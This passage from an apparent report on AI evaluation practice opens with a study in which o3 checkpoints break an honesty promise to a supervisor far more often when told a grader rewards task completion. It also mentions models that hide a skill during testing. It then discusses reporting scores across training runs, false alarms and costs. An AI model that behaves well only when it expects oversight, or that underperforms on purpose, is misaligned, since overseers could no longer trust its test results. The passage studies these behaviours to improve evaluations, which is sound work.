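Fine-tuning can also show whether good behaviour depends on what a model expects its evaluators to reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They trained one copy of a checkpoint on invented documents describing an automated grader that rewards finishing the task, and another copy on invented documents describing a grader that rewards honesty. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest with its supervisor.

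| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended far more on its beliefs about the grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that such a model could do well on safety tests and still behave badly where it expects no oversight. So a good score for the released model is less reassuring than the objection assumes, regardless of what other runs would have done.

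With about 300 answers per condition, the margin of error is 6 points or less, so the result is strong evidence about these checkpoints but much weaker evidence about the training recipe. All the checkpoints come from one run, so the study can't show whether another o3 run would have changed as much, or at the same stage. The error bars cover only variation in the answers. Training more copies on the same documents would show how much the result depends on the fine-tuning seed.

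### What to report

The right figure depends on the decision:

| Decision | Most relevant result |
|---|---|
| Release the tested weights, with no further training by anyone | That model's own score, after serious attempts at elicitation |
| Train again with the same recipe | Share of runs above the threshold, with its interval |
| Train a larger model | The same share at each smaller size |
| Publish weights or offer fine-tuning | Share of fine-tuned copies above the threshold |
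| Decide whether a model has a hidden skill | Best elicitation run, with the number of attempts |

A developer that trained several runs can make all of these judgements possible by publishing four things.

1. **Every run.** The report should list each score with its seed, checkpoint, prompt policy and number of test questions. It should include runs that crashed or that the developer stopped early, because these may differ from the rest. In the example, a list of eight scores of 5% and two of 80% takes one line and prevents the mistake that the mean invites.

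2. **The share above the threshold.** For the ten pilots this is 20%, with an interval from 3% to 56%. A result of "none of ten" should likewise come with its upper limit of 26%. The developer needs to set the threshold before seeing the scores, since it could otherwise place it just above the best run.

3. **The best run and the number tried.** The best score shows what the recipe can produce but, like the best prompt's score, it tends to rise with every extra attempt. "80%, the best of ten" is therefore more informative than "80%".

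4. **The strategy clusters.** Two runs that score 80% on a hacking test may need different safeguards if, for example, one recalls known flaws and the other searches for new ones. The low-scoring runs need the same attention, because some may lack the skill while others have it and refuse to use it. With only two runs above the threshold, the developer should describe what each one does and not claim to have found a general type.

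Some of this information could help an attacker if the skill is dangerous. A developer can give the full list to outside reviewers and publish only the counts and the interval. Anthropic's policy already provides for reviewers who see unredacted reports, so this would be a small addition.

### Cost and false alarms

Repeating a frontier training run ten times is impractical for most purposes, but repeating stages that need less compute is more realistic. The ten small runs behind the SimHack forecasts took about 133 hours of processor time in total, while each run of the larger model took about 49 hours. Ten runs of one large recipe would have taken nearly four times as long as all ten small runs, which were used for all eight recipes.

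Ten pilots that each used 1% of the main run's computation would add 10% to the computation needed for training. OpenAI already accepts a similar overhead for monitoring, which it estimates adds roughly 20% to the computation needed to run the models it monitors. Repeated elicitation can take much less computation than pilots because it starts from a finished model. It also directly tests the model that the developer will release, so it is the best use of a limited budget.

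Testing more runs also raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose the threshold is 50%, every run has a true success rate of 40%, and each takes a separate random test of 100 questions. One run has a 1.7% chance of scoring above the threshold. The chance that at least one run does so is 16% with ten runs and 82% with a hundred. If any score above the threshold triggered safeguards, almost every recipe of this kind would trigger them once enough runs were tested.

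Retesting would identify most of the runs that were flagged by chance. If the developer gives each flagged run 400 fresh questions, a run with a true rate of 40% has less than a one in 10,000 chance of exceeding 50% again, while a run with a true rate of 80% would almost always do so.

The opposite error can occur if a developer under pressure to release retrains until a model scores below the threshold. If each model's true rate is 55%, one model has an 18% chance of scoring 50% or less on 100 questions, and the chance that at least one of five models does so is nearly two-thirds. Publishing a list of every run would expose the retraining, and a fresh test of the chosen model would usually correct the error.

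Even when a pilot run really crosses the threshold, the release model may not. In the ten-pilot example, about four in five release models would be below the threshold. Cancelling a release because of a pilot would therefore be wasteful, though it would be careless to ignore the result. A reasonable compromise is for developers to respond to pilot results with precautions that are easy to reverse, such as tighter security and more elicitation, and to use the release model's own results to decide whether it needs the most burdensome safeguards. OpenAI took a similar approach with Astra when it tightened security and paused some internal work 25 days before it concluded that the model had reached the Critical level.
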